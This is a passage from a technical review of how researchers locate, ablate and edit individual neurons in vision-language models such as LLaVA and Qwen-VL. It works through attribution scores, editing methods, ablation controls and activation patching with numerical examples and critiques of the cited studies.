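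$$a\,\big[(v+\Delta v)\cdot e_{\text{old}}-(v+\Delta v)\cdot e_{\text{new}}\big]+\beta\,\lVert\Delta v\rVert$$

The first part is the neuron's contribution to the old word minus its contribution to the new one, using the activation a from one picture. The second part penalizes large changes, weighted by β.

If a is positive, the first part of the loss falls fastest when Δv points along e_new − e_old. A change of size s in this direction alters the loss by −s(aD − β), where D is the length of e_new − e_old. If aD is larger than β, the loss keeps falling as s grows, without reaching a minimum. If aD is smaller, the loss is lowest at Δv = 0. The penalty therefore slows or prevents the edit, but the edit's final size depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. The result is close to the edit that Dai and colleagues made in BERT.

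A made-up neuron with an activation of 3 adds 0.5 per unit of activation to "bird" and 0.1 to "cat", so it raises "bird" by 1.2 more than "cat". If the word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, adding 0.5(e_cat − e_bird) to the neuron's output vector changes these amounts to 0 for "bird" and 0.6 for "cat". The neuron then raises "cat" by 1.8 more than "bird", a shift of 3.0 towards "cat". The same edit produces a shift of 2.0 on another picture of a bird where the activation is 2, and no shift on a picture where the neuron is inactive.

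LLaVA behaved similarly. Pan and colleagues calculated the edit from a photograph with the caption "a bird walking on the beach near the water". After the edit, the caption began with "a cat" and was otherwise identical. LLaVA also captioned an image of a different bird, standing in a puddle on a city street, as "a cat sitting in a puddle of water". Its caption for an image of a river with a waterfall did not change.

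The second bird shows that some of the edited neurons are active for different pictures of birds. It provides little evidence about what their output weights contained before the edit, because the added vector would have had the same effect in any neuron that was equally active at that moment. The river is also an easy test of side effects, and a photograph of a dog would have been harder.

Success rates over many edits are available for FiNE, a later neuron-editing method by Pan and colleagues. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, tested it on facts about pictured people and things, so the figures are only a rough guide to caption words. As a measure of side effects, they compared the model's outputs before and after the edit, on a scale where 100 means no change:

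| Model | New answer, with picture | New answer, text only | Similarity to old outputs, with picture | Similarity to old outputs, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 97.0% | 92.7% | 34.1 | 28.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 86.5% | 68.3% | 48.8 | 40.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 92.3% | 79.8% | 18.2 | 18.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning scored 20.4 for similarity on LLaVA with a picture. Editing only selected neurons thus preserved more of the model's other output than fine-tuning did, but much of that output still changed.

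### A changed word or a changed perception?

In InstructBLIP, the edit from "cat" to "clock" turned "a white cat sleeping in a tree" into "a white clock sleeping in a tree". The rest of the caption, including "sleeping", still fits the cat. This is unsurprising because all the layers before the first edited neuron process the picture exactly as before, including whatever they compute to tell a cat from a clock.

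Some of LLaVA's captions adapted to the new word. The cat became "a white iPhone lying on a tree stump", and the bird on the beach became a horse "enjoying the waves". But a language model receives its own earlier words as input. Once "iPhone" is in the caption, "lying" is more likely than "sleeping", even if the way the model represents the picture hasn't changed.

The captions support only the claim that the edited neurons help determine which word LLaVA writes. Questions that avoid the noun could show whether the edit also changed what the model recognizes. If it did, LLaVA should no longer answer that the animal on the beach has feathers.

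### Why the two scores point to different layers

In GPT-J, the neurons with high gradient scores were mostly in layers 5 to 10 of 28, whereas the direct score usually favours late layers. The choice of model alone can't explain this, because the two scores also disagree within a single model. *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top neuron for "kite" in LLaVA-NeXT is in layer 4 by the gradient score and layer 31 by the direct score. In Janus-Pro, a model that also generates images, the layers are 6 and 29. For the church in LLaVA, Pan and colleagues list the top three neurons in layers 24, 9 and 20 by the gradient score and in layers 31, 34 and 39 by the direct score.

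A model with two neurons can produce both results. The first neuron is in layer 6 and has an activation of 3 on the image patch that shows a horse. Its output vector is at right angles to the vector for "horse". An attention head in layer 15 copies 20% of that output to the last position, where the second neuron, in layer 25, multiplies it by 5. The second neuron's activation is therefore 3 × 0.2 × 5 = 3. Each unit of this activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "horse", for a total of 1.5.

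The late neuron's direct score is 1.5. The early neuron scores 0 because it isn't active at the last position and its output doesn't resemble the word. The gradient score at the image patch reverses this ranking. Each extra unit of the early neuron's activation raises the logit by 0.2 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so its score is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The late neuron scores 0 because it is inactive at the patch.

| | Direct score | Gradient score at the patch | Loss in logit if removed |
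|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron in layer 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Neuron in layer 25 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The model needs both neurons, and each method finds only one of them. In the last layer of a real model, the gradient score at an image token is exactly zero, because no later attention head can carry the neuron's output to the caption. The direct score instead underrates neurons in early layers, because those layers mostly write vectors that later layers process further.

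So when Pan and colleagues count the fragments on the gradient neurons' word lists against the gradient method, they are judging readability, not influence. *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Fang, Bi and colleagues, shows how much the two can differ. It applies several methods to GILL, another model that produces both text and images, and uses BERTScore to compare the neurons' word lists with captions of the picture. The direct score reached 0.618, gradient times activation 0.486, the stepwise gradient method of Dai and colleagues 0.276, and the method that measures each neuron's causal effect on the output 0.273, the lowest of all. Choosing neurons by activation alone gave 0.624, slightly more than the direct score, although in BERT such neurons had hardly any effect on the answer.

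Fang and colleagues recognized that the direct score misses effects through later attention, so they normalized the direct scores and the activations separately and used whichever was larger for each neuron. This raised the result only to 0.640, which is within the reported variation. A high activation is also a poor substitute for an indirect effect, since it doesn't show whether any later component uses the neuron's output.

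The layer also depends on the model. In Fang and colleagues' examples from GILL, the top neurons by gradient are in layers 26 to 29, near the end of the language model. The position at which they took the gradient may explain this, since the late neuron in the example above would also score 1.5 at the last position. When Fu and colleagues applied Pan's direct score to questions about facts, the top neurons were in late layers in LLaVA and Qwen-VL. In InstructBLIP, they moved to earlier layers when a picture accompanied the question.

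Those InstructBLIP neurons also had only about 2% overlap with the top neurons for the same fact when the question came as text alone, for both the top 50 and the top 1,000. In Qwen-VL the overlap was around 30%. A neuron with a high direct score on a picture therefore may not do the same job for text, though the name "multimodal neuron" might suggest that it does.

### Concepts that need several word pieces

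Both scores begin with the logit of a single token, but language models split many words and nearly all phrases into several tokens. No single logit corresponds to "fire hydrant". Wang and colleagues avoid the vocabulary altogether by comparing the model's activations with and without the object in the picture:

1. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, draws pictures from captions that mention the concept. Its own attention weights show which parts of each picture the words "fire hydrant" influenced most.
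2. The model under study receives each picture twice, once intact and once with random noise in place of the patches that show the hydrant.
3. It writes a caption for both versions. For every neuron, the researchers average the activation over all the words written and subtract the second average from the first.
4. For each picture, they keep the 100 neurons with the largest differences.

In one case, LLaVA-NeXT described a man sitting on the grass next to a red fire hydrant. After the masking, it described only a person sitting on the grass, so the masking evidently removed the hydrant and little else. However, the two captions contain different words, and the activations come from the positions where the model writes those words. Some of the selected neurons may therefore respond to the word "hydrant" or "red" that the model has just written, rather than to the object in the picture.

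Different pictures yield different neurons, so Wang and colleagues combine them in a fuzzy set. An element of an ordinary set is either in it or out, whereas an element of a fuzzy set belongs to it to a degree between 0 and 1. The degree of membership of neuron j is

$$\mu_j=\text{Norm}\Big(c_j\sqrt{\bar\Delta_j}\Big)$$

where c is the share of pictures in which the neuron made the top 100, and Δ̄ is its average activation difference in those pictures. Norm rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Suppose one neuron appears for 90% of the pictures with an average difference of 0.64, a second for 30% with 1.44, and a third for 5% with 0.16. The products are 0.72, 0.36 and 0.02, and the memberships are 1, 0.49 and 0. The second neuron reacts most strongly when it reacts at all, but the first does so far more reliably.

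Wang and colleagues keep the top fifth of the neurons, ranked by membership. Across 80 object categories, this left an average of 601 neurons per concept in LLaVA-NeXT (0.17% of the total) and 847 in Janus-Pro (0.26%). Each neuron's membership depends only on its own activations, although they present the fuzzy set as a model of how neurons work together. The method therefore cannot distinguish a pair of neurons that matters only in combination from two that act separately.

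The word lists fit their concepts only slightly better than those from the older methods. On single-token concepts in LLaVA-NeXT, their BERTScore was 0.560, compared with 0.549 for the direct score and 0.533 for the gradient score. These differences are far smaller than those Pan and colleagues found, perhaps because Wang and colleagues considered only neurons with readable word lists, which removes the gradient score's main weakness. For concepts of several tokens, BERTScore was 0.411. The word lists of the top neurons for "traffic light" in LLaVA-NeXT contained words for signs, exits and colours, so the concept seems to be assembled from more general parts.

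These neurons matched the location of objects better than those found with the direct score or the gradient score. For a chair in one photograph, the overlap between the active area and the chair's outline (intersection over union) was 0.52, compared with 0.31 for the direct score and 0.34 for the gradient score. Neuron rankings were similar for objects of the same broad category, such as two kinds of animal, but not for unrelated objects. Most of the neurons were in the higher layers, as with the direct score. This is expected because the method records activations while the model writes, so it covers the same kind of positions.

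Wang and colleagues also used the neurons to improve answers to questions about images. They found a second group of neurons for question words such as "where" and "how many", then amplified each neuron in both groups in proportion to its membership. Accuracy rose by only 0.11 to 0.23 percentage points across two models and two collections of questions. Giving every neuron a membership of 0.5 instead lowered LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on one collection from 64.5% to 62.1%, although this may also have amplified the neurons more strongly overall.

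Switching neurons off had a larger effect. On the same collection, setting fewer than 1% of LLaVA-NeXT's neurons to zero reduced performance by around 10%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons hardly changed it. The selected neurons included those for question words, so an unknown part of the loss may have come from the model handling the question less well.

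## Sorting neurons by modality, task and culture, and testing the sorting by ablation

A search for caption neurons starts from a word, such as "bird", and finds the neurons that promote it. Researchers can also start from the neurons and work out what each one responds to. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) did this for all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B and classified each one as visual, text, multimodal or unknown.

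### Visual, text, multimodal and unknown neurons

Xu and colleagues ran 23,000 photographs with detailed descriptions through the model and recorded every neuron's activation at every image token and text token. They scaled each neuron's activations from 0 to 10, with 10 as the neuron's maximum and negative values set to 0. For each neuron, they kept the 50 examples that activated it most. The image in an example counts as active if the neuron's activation exceeds 2 on more than four image tokens, and the text counts as active if the activation exceeds 3 on more than two text tokens. An example with an active image and inactive text is visual, one with both active is multimodal, and one with neither active is unknown. If 45 of a neuron's 50 examples are visual, its probability of being a visual neuron is 90%.

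These are the shares of neurons with a probability above 80% for one class, in LLaVA and in a second model, InternVL 2.5:

| Model | Visual | Text | Multimodal | Unknown | No clear class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.4% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 5.7% | 69.2% |
| InternVL 2.5 (8B) | 8.6% | 5.6% | 3.5% | 12.8% | 69.5% |

More than two thirds of the neurons in both models have no clear class. Xu and colleagues checked which layers contained the 10,000 most typical neurons of each class. Visual and text neurons were common in the early and middle layers and rare in the late ones, while multimodal neurons were more common in the late layers. One multimodal neuron responded to pictures of aeroplanes and airports and to the words for them, and another responded to both doughnuts and carrots.

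The label "unknown" is misleading. Xu and colleagues describe these neurons as weakly active and perhaps redundant, but activation is measured relative to each neuron's own maximum, so a neuron that fires strongly on only one word per description would be classed as unknown. When Xu and colleagues removed the 14.6% of LLaVA's neurons most likely to be unknown, accuracy on 1,000 questions about images fell from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 54.3%. The unknown neurons therefore matter less than average, but the model does use them.

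### Scoring an explanation by simulation

A neuron's class identifies the kind of token it responds to, but not which objects or words. To find those, Xu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o five of the neuron's top examples, with the inactive parts of each image dimmed and the activation written next to each word, and had it summarize in one sentence what the neuron responds to. GPT-4o described one neuron as responding to indoor settings when given ordinary photographs, but to lamps when given the dimmed versions.

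They then tested whether the sentence predicts the neuron's activations on other examples. For images, a segmentation program outlined whatever matched the sentence. Patches inside the outline got a simulated activation of 1, and patches outside it got 0. For text, GPT-4o predicted an activation for every word. The score is the correlation between simulated and real activations. Suppose four patches have real activations of 8, 6, 0 and 0. If the program outlines the first two, the correlation is 0.98. If it also outlines the third, the correlation falls to 0.57.

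Over 800 clear cases per class, the average score was 0.160 for visual neurons, 0.240 for text neurons and 0.235 for multimodal neurons. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in a neuron's activations, and the test examples came from the neuron's top 20, where an explanation should work best. When GPT-4o was given five random examples instead of top ones, its explanations of visual neurons still scored 0.140. The explanations therefore describe most visual neurons poorly, although the all-or-nothing outlines may be part of the problem.

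### What an ablation has to show

Xu and colleagues removed only the unknown neurons, so their experiments don't show whether the visual neurons are needed for seeing or the text neurons for reading. Removing either group could show that it is necessary, provided that other abilities survive and removing a matched random set of neurons does much less damage.

Random neurons were a weak control in the caption experiments on GPT-J and LLaVA. A better control is a set of neurons selected by the same method for a different ability.

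### HONES: neurons that depend on a task's attention heads

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, looked for the neurons behind whole tasks. They worked with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from Alibaba, and used the same 12,000 COCO photographs for four tasks: answering a question, reading the text inside a marked box, writing a caption and picking the right caption out of 50 (retrieval). Their method, HONES, has three steps:

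1. It replaces the output of one attention head with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measures how much the task score falls. The 30 most important heads in LLaVA, or 25 in Qwen, go on to the next step.
2. For each neuron j, it computes c_j, the neuron's direct contribution to the correct answer at the last position of the input. This is close to the direct score that Pan and colleagues used for caption words, except that the vector for a single word gives way to an average over the words of the answer.
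3. It disables each important head in turn and computes the contribution again. The neuron's score is the average loss:

$$I_j=\sum_h w_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(c_j-c_j^{(h)},\,0\big)\big]$$

Here c_j^(h) is the contribution without head h, and the weight w_h is the head's share of the total importance. Suppose a neuron contributes 1.5 to the answer, 0.5 without head A and 1.4 without head B, and the heads have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Its score is 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775. A neuron whose contribution stays at 3 when either head is removed scores 0, because its contribution does not depend on the information those heads bring in.

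A head cannot affect the layers before it, so a neuron in an earlier layer than all the important heads also scores 0. The chosen neurons lie mainly in layers 10 to 20 and after layer 25, but the method could hardly have found any near the input.

Wang, Hu and Jiang then masked the top 1% of neurons for each task, using photographs that had played no part in choosing them. The table gives the loss as a percentage of the original score:

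| Model | Neurons masked | Questions | Reading text | Captions | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | HONES | 27.3 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA | HONES without heads | 10.2 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| LLaVA | highest average activation | 6.8 | 15.5 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA | random | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen | HONES | 36.5 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen | random | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

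Taking the heads into account helps. Highly active neurons are a fairer control than random neurons. On LLaVA's question answering, HONES also did better than a gradient method (20.8%) and a form of activation patching on groups of neurons (18.0%).

### Neurons that several tasks share

The four lists of neurons overlap, so masking the neurons unique to one list can test whether other abilities survive. Masking those found only on LLaVA's list for reading text lowered the text-reading score by 6.5% and slightly raised the other three scores. Masking those found only on the question-answering list lowered the question-answering score by 5.9% and the others by 1.3% to 1.5%. These groups meet both conditions, but the effects are small and link the neurons to a task, which is much broader than a piece of knowledge.

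Masking neurons on more than one task's list usually did more damage than masking neurons specific to one task. Masking the neurons shared by question answering and retrieval lowered the question-answering score by 10.7% in LLaVA and 26.0% in Qwen, compared with 5.9% and 14.8% for neurons specific to question answering. For three of the four tasks, the shared group that did the most damage when masked was common to question answering and exactly one other task. Wang, Hu and Jiang call this a hub effect. The experimental design may contribute to it, because in the retrieval task the model answers "yes" or "no" to whether a caption fits a picture, which is itself a form of question answering.

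Captioning was the exception. Its most damaging group was common to three tasks: captioning, question answering and reading text. The researchers suspected that this was because all their photographs contain written words, so they painted over the words and repeated the test:

| Neurons masked | LLaVA, original | LLaVA, words hidden | Qwen, original | Qwen, words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by captioning, questions and reading | 14.3% | 4.4% | 16.1% | 7.7% |
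| Shared by captioning and questions only | 5.0% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 13.3% |

With the words hidden, captioning followed the same pattern as the other tasks. This is a good experiment because it changes only the suspected cause, and the result moves in the predicted direction in both models. It also shows that which neurons are identified as "the neurons for captioning" depends on the photographs the researchers use.

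Learning a separate scaling factor for each neuron in the shared group whose ablation did the most damage, with all the weights frozen, improved both models. LLaVA's accuracy on questions rose from 65.2% to 67.3%, and its score for reading text rose from 0.576 to 0.602. Qwen's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 69.1%, and its reading score from 0.658 to 0.679. Learned factors for random neurons hardly changed the scores. But multiplying all the selected neurons by one common factor raised LLaVA's accuracy on questions to 66.6%, so most of that gain did not need individual factors.

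Some of the reported numbers need checking. On the text-reading task, three of the comparison methods have the same losses in LLaVA as in Qwen, to two decimals. In a further test on other data sets, the largest losses for the four tasks are 36.50%, 21.00%, 24.80% and 5.35%, identical to the figures for Qwen on the original photographs, so this test only weakly supports the claim that the pattern holds on new data.

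### Culture-selective neurons

Knowledge about one country's food, clothes and landmarks is a narrower category than a task. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that matter more for one culture than for others. They used CVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about photographs from many countries. One question is at which festival people typically eat the sweet in the picture. The researchers defined a culture as a country-language pair and merged some pairs, leaving 25 groups. They asked every question in English so that they would not confuse, for example, neurons for the Japanese language with neurons for Japanese culture.

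They used half of the questions to choose neurons and the other half to test them. For each neuron and culture, they counted the share of tokens at which the activation was positive, using only questions that the model had answered correctly. Their selection rule, ConAct, assigns each neuron to the culture with the highest share and scores it by subtracting the second-highest share from the highest. For example, a neuron that is active at 30% of tokens for Japan, 29% for South Korea and 10% everywhere else scores only 1 point. A neuron that is active at 20% for Japan and 12% for the next-highest culture scores 8. A rule based on the distance from the average would rank the first neuron higher, even though it barely distinguishes Japan from South Korea.

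For each culture they set the top 1% of neurons to zero. Averaged over the cultures, accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Same culture | Other cultures | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.52 | −0.64 | −0.19 |
| Pangea-7B | −4.33 | −0.72 | +1.02 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.50 |

The column for other cultures is the strongest control in any of these studies. It gives the results of ablating the same number of neurons, picked by the same rule for a different culture, so it rules out that the rule merely finds neurons important for every question. Qwen and Pangea (a model built for broad multilingual coverage) pass this test clearly. LLaVA barely passes, and its neurons differ less from culture to culture. In Qwen, 12.3% of neurons varied in activity between cultures by more than their own average activity, compared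 with 0.03% in LLaVA.

Even in Qwen, the neurons account for only part of the model's knowledge. Median accuracy was about 60% before the ablation, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so a loss of 5.5 points left most of the ability intact. The effect is also inconsistent in smaller groups. When Zhao and colleagues split India into six language groups, removing a group's own neurons changed accuracy on that group's questions by between −3.0 and +4.0 points. The 4.0-point rise was for Marathi, which had 101 test questions, so it amounts to four answers. For Mexico, however, accuracy fell by 6.8 points.

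It is unclear what these neurons represent. A neuron assigned to Mongolia could respond to grassland, to a style of clothing or to the word "Mongolia" in the questions. Their location is also uncertain. Most of Qwen's culture-selective neurons were in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8 of 28, although the study's introduction describes them as concentrated in the middle and late layers.

### Units shared with text-only models

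Most vision-language models contain a language model that was first trained on text, so they may solve a geometry problem with a diagram using the same units that a text-only model uses for a word problem. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models, each made up of a text-only model that solved arithmetic word problems and a vision-language model that solved geometry problems with pictures. They counted a unit as important if setting its weights to zero changed its layer's output by more than a threshold on every problem.

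Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text-only Qwen2.5-Math-7B shared 4,703 of the 6,312 units that were important in at least one of them (74.5%). The overlap was between 68% and 72% for three other pairs and 48.0% for the fifth. But Cui and colleagues use "neuron" for any row or column of the attention and feed-forward matrices. Most of the shared units were in the matrices that compute attention keys, which help determine the positions a head copies from. Few of the shared units are therefore neurons in the sense used for the other studies.

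One would also expect a large overlap because the two models began as copies of the same language model, and fine-tuning them in different ways leaves much of the original in both. Tying the overlap to multi-step reasoning would require comparing it with the overlap on an easy task, such as copying a sentence.

The ablation doesn't establish the tie either. Removing the shared units reduced three vision-language models to a score of zero on every benchmark, whereas removing random units from the same layers and matrices lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 48.8 to 36.4 on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. Cui and colleagues conclude that the shared units are necessary for reasoning and specific to it. The control supports the claim that they are necessary. But the scores also fell to zero on ScienceQA, which is largely multiple choice, and on POPE, which asks yes-or-no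 questions about whether an object is in the picture. A model that had lost only its ability to reason would still guess some of the ScienceQA answers correctly. A score of zero suggests that the models no longer produced usable answers. The selection rule makes that likely, since it keeps only units that matter on every problem.

Cui and colleagues also transferred weights from the text-only model to the vision-language model. For each matrix, they computed the difference between the two models' weights, reduced it to its r strongest components and added a fraction β of the result, but only in the rows or columns of the shared units:

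$$W_{new}=W_{VL}+\beta\,M\big([W_{text}-W_{VL}]_r\big)$$

M sets everything outside the shared units to zero. The procedure requires no training on images. When the models wrote out their reasoning, MathVista scores rose from 48.8 to 53.3 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 52.6 to 55.2 in the 3B version, but by less than one point in the three models from other families. POPE scores changed by at most 1.1 points, so the procedure seems to have left the models' visual perception largely intact.

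Larger gains elsewhere probably have a simpler explanation. On MMMU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, one model went from 0.000 to 0.186. No model that gives valid answers scores exactly zero on such a test, so the model may mostly have learned from the transfer to answer in the required format. As with ROME, a successful edit is poor evidence of where knowledge is stored. Cui and colleagues tried several formulas for merging the shared units and got broadly similar results, but it would have been more informative to compare them with merging the same number of unshared units.

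### Four neurons whose removal breaks LLaVA

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) searches for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. Its method, CAN, removes neurons progressively until this happens. Removing four neurons was enough in LLaVA-1.5-7B, while InstructBLIP, which has a language model of the same size, took a few thousand. The quality of the models' expression declined first, and then they suddenly failed completely. Most of the critical neurons were in the language model, particularly in the down-projection, the feed-forward layer's output matrix W_out.

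The vision components were much more robust than the language model. The study measured how well captions matched images with CLIP, and how fluent the text was with perplexity, which is low when the model finds each next word easy to predict. For pictures of dogs, masking 20,000 neurons in InstructBLIP's image encoder (8.35% of them) lowered the CLIP score from 31.4 to 21.8 but raised perplexity only from 1.75 to 3.55, so the captions matched the images less well but remained fairly fluent. Masking 70 neurons in the module that condenses the image had about the same effect. Masking the critical neurons in the language model made both measures drastically worse.

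The four neurons fail the first condition because no other ability survives their removal. They would easily pass the second, because removing four random neurons out of hundreds of thousands almost never has an effect. A random control therefore doesn't rule out general damage that looks like the loss of specific knowledge. For example, someone who tested the model only on pictures of horses would find that removing the four neurons stops it from producing the word "horse" and that removing random ones has no effect.

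Setting a single unit to zero may break a model even though the unit carries no information about the picture. Large language models typically contain a few units whose activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual and hardly change with the input. Later layers have learned to use these values much like constants, so zeroing one gives those layers input unlike anything in training. Replacing the activation with its average would test this explanation. If it is right, the model should keep working, because the average is close to the normal value.

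The HONES experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B complicate this explanation. Masking the 1% of neurons with the highest average activations (about 3,500) lowered the model's question-answering score by only 6.8%. If the four critical neurons had been among them, the model should have collapsed. Their activations may not be extreme, or the two studies may use "neuron" for different units. In a gated feed-forward layer, a neuron can look ordinary if only one of the two factors in its activation is measured. A "neuron" in the down-projection could also be one number in the layer's output rather than a hidden unit.

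### Hub neurons

He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, chose units by their relations to other units instead of by their activations. Their "neurons" are the individual numbers in the vector at each position after a layer, not feed-forward units. For one image and question, they computed the correlation r_ij between every two units i and j across all the tokens, and added up the absolute values:

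$$d_i=\sum_j |r_{ij}|$$

The hubs are the 1% of units with the highest totals. A unit with a small activation can still be a hub if its activation rises and falls with those of many other units, or consistently moves in the opposite direction. The hubs were largely the same across different inputs, especially in the middle layers, and they recurred more reliably than the units with the highest activations.

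Setting the hubs to zero lowered accuracy more than removing the most active units or random ones. The effect was largest at layer 11 in InternVL3-1B and at layer 0 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. He and colleagues also scaled a single hub in InternVL3-1B and five in the Qwen model. Performance fell whether they raised or lowered the activations, so it seems to depend on each hub staying within its usual range. In a third test, they overwrote one of the two most strongly connected units. Replacing its activation with a copy of the other unit's did little harm, a random vector did more, and the copied activation with its sign reversed did the most.

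Hubs therefore pass the comparison with random units and the harder comparison with highly active units. But there is no sign that they are specific to anything, since scaling them impaired both tasks in the experiment, naming colours and counting objects. This is unsurprising because hubs are values in the residual stream, where a change at layer 0 affects nearly the whole language model.

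## Where facts about a pictured person or place are retrieved

Removing culture-selective neurons lowers a model's accuracy on questions about a whole country, but it can't show where the model finds a particular fact. To answer "Which city is this building located in?" about a photograph of the Space Needle, a model has to recognise the tower and then recall that it is in Seattle. If the question names the Space Needle, the model only has to recall the city. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) treats the link from picture to name and the link from name to city as separate pieces of knowledge, which different layers may hold.

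Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, measured how much less accurately models recall facts about a subject when they must first identify it from a picture. They showed several models pictures of famous people, landmarks, paintings and logos, and tested each model only on the subjects it could name. LLaVA-1.5-7B named 925 subjects. It answered 45.3% of factual questions about them correctly when the question gave the name, but only 27.6% when a picture replaced the name. When the question was about a person's spouse or child, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture, which the model had evidently recognised without recalling the fact. The drop was smaller for Qwen2-VL, at 4.3 percentage points.

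### Patching with noise and with swapped words

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, built the first activation patching tool for a vision-language model. They applied it to BLIP, which processes the question with a 12-layer encoder that takes in the image through cross-attention, then generates the answer with a 12-layer decoder. They distorted all 577 image vectors with noise, asked about the colours of things in the picture, and restored one state at a time. Restoring a state had much effect only in the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the decoder.

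Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process the image and question separately until the end, or that its last layers might override the earlier ones. BLIP's design favours the second explanation. Its question encoder repeatedly takes in information from the distorted image, so a state restored in an early layer soon mixes with corrupted information again. A question about colour also requires no recall, since the answer is visible in the image.

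In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) studied questions that do require recall, using LLaVA-7B and a smaller model based on Phi-2. They first added noise to LLaVA's 576 image tokens and to the words "this building", but this did so much damage that they could not recover the answer anywhere, even by restoring ten layers at a time. They then created the corrupted run by keeping the photograph unchanged and replacing "this building" in the question with "Taj Mahal". The model no longer needs the photograph to answer this question, and the probability of "Seattle", the answer in the clean run, falls. They copied one layer's output at one position from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how much that probability rose again.

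Basu and colleagues assembled the 9,700 questions in VQA-Constraints for these experiments (although the sizes they list for its three parts add up to only about 7,700). The largest effects in LLaVA came from feed-forward layers 1 to 4, at the position of the phrase that refers to the picture. In the text-only language model on which LLaVA is based, the effects peaked in layers 4 to 7 for questions that named their subject. Restoring a single layer produced an effect in LLaVA, whereas the text-only model required restoring five at once. Questions with a further written condition, such as a film that the pictured director made in 2006, required at least six, and the effects extended into the middle layers.

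Basu and colleagues also calculated how much each position adds to another through attention. The last 36 or so image tokens added most to the phrase "this building", doing so in the first attention layer. Attention in layers 16 and 17 then carried information from the phrase to the end of the question. The researchers suggested that the last image tokens might summarise the picture.

In LLaVA's 24 × 24 grid, those 36 tokens cover the bottom row and a half of the image, probably the street in a photograph of the Space Needle. CLIP's encoder may well store information about the whole picture there, but these are also the image tokens nearest to the question, and attention may be stronger at nearby positions. Deleting them and checking whether the model still answers "Seattle" would be a better test than measuring attention.

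### Editing the early layers

To test whether the early layers hold facts, Basu and colleagues edited them with a method they called MultEdit. Like ROME, it treats the output matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a memory. The key k is the input to that matrix at the last token of "this building". Gradient descent finds a value z* that makes the model answer correctly, and a formula then changes the matrix so that k produces nearly z*. Their solution is equivalent to

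$$W_{new}=W+\frac{(z^*-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{\lambda+\lVert k\rVert^2}$$

where λ penalizes large changes. They set λ to 0.01, so if k has length 1, the edit moves the output for k 99% of the way to z*.

On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, the edit raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.82, and to 0.76 when the questions were reworded. For facts about rare landmarks, the average probability after editing was 0.83 on the original questions and 0.79 on reworded ones. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by about 1.5%, less than with fine-tuning.

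A harder test would be to ask the edited model about other buildings. Under the formula, the edit also shifts the layer's output for any other input q in the direction of the new answer, by an amount proportional to the dot product k · q. If a photograph of the Eiffel Tower gives a key whose dot product with k is 0.9, its output moves by 89% of the full correction. The key comes from the words "this building" near the start of the network, so it could be very similar for all buildings, and the edited model might then place the Eiffel Tower in Seattle too. Basu and colleagues' average accuracy on unrelated questions doesn't rule this out, because those questions came from sets about general knowledge and film directors.

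Their tests also don't show which association the edit changed. A model that now answers "Paris" for the Space Needle might associate the Space Needle with Paris, or it might identify the tower in the picture as the Eiffel Tower. Asking the model to name the building would distinguish the two.

### What the swapped words can locate

The clean and corrupted runs use the same photograph. LLaVA's image tokens come before the question, and information in its language model flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the states of the image tokens are also the same in both runs. Copying them from one run to the other changes nothing, so the experiment cannot detect recognition that takes place at the image tokens, in any layer.

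The runs differ in the phrase, which allows another explanation of the early peak. Text-only models retrieve facts about a named subject in fairly early feed-forward layers, at the end of its name. In the corrupted run, those layers presumably add "Agra" and "India" at the word "Mahal". Overwriting their output removes these facts and leaves the photograph as the best source for a city. The probability of "Seattle" would then rise even if layers 1 to 4 held nothing about the Space Needle. In that case, the experiment shows where LLaVA processes the decoy name, "Taj Mahal".

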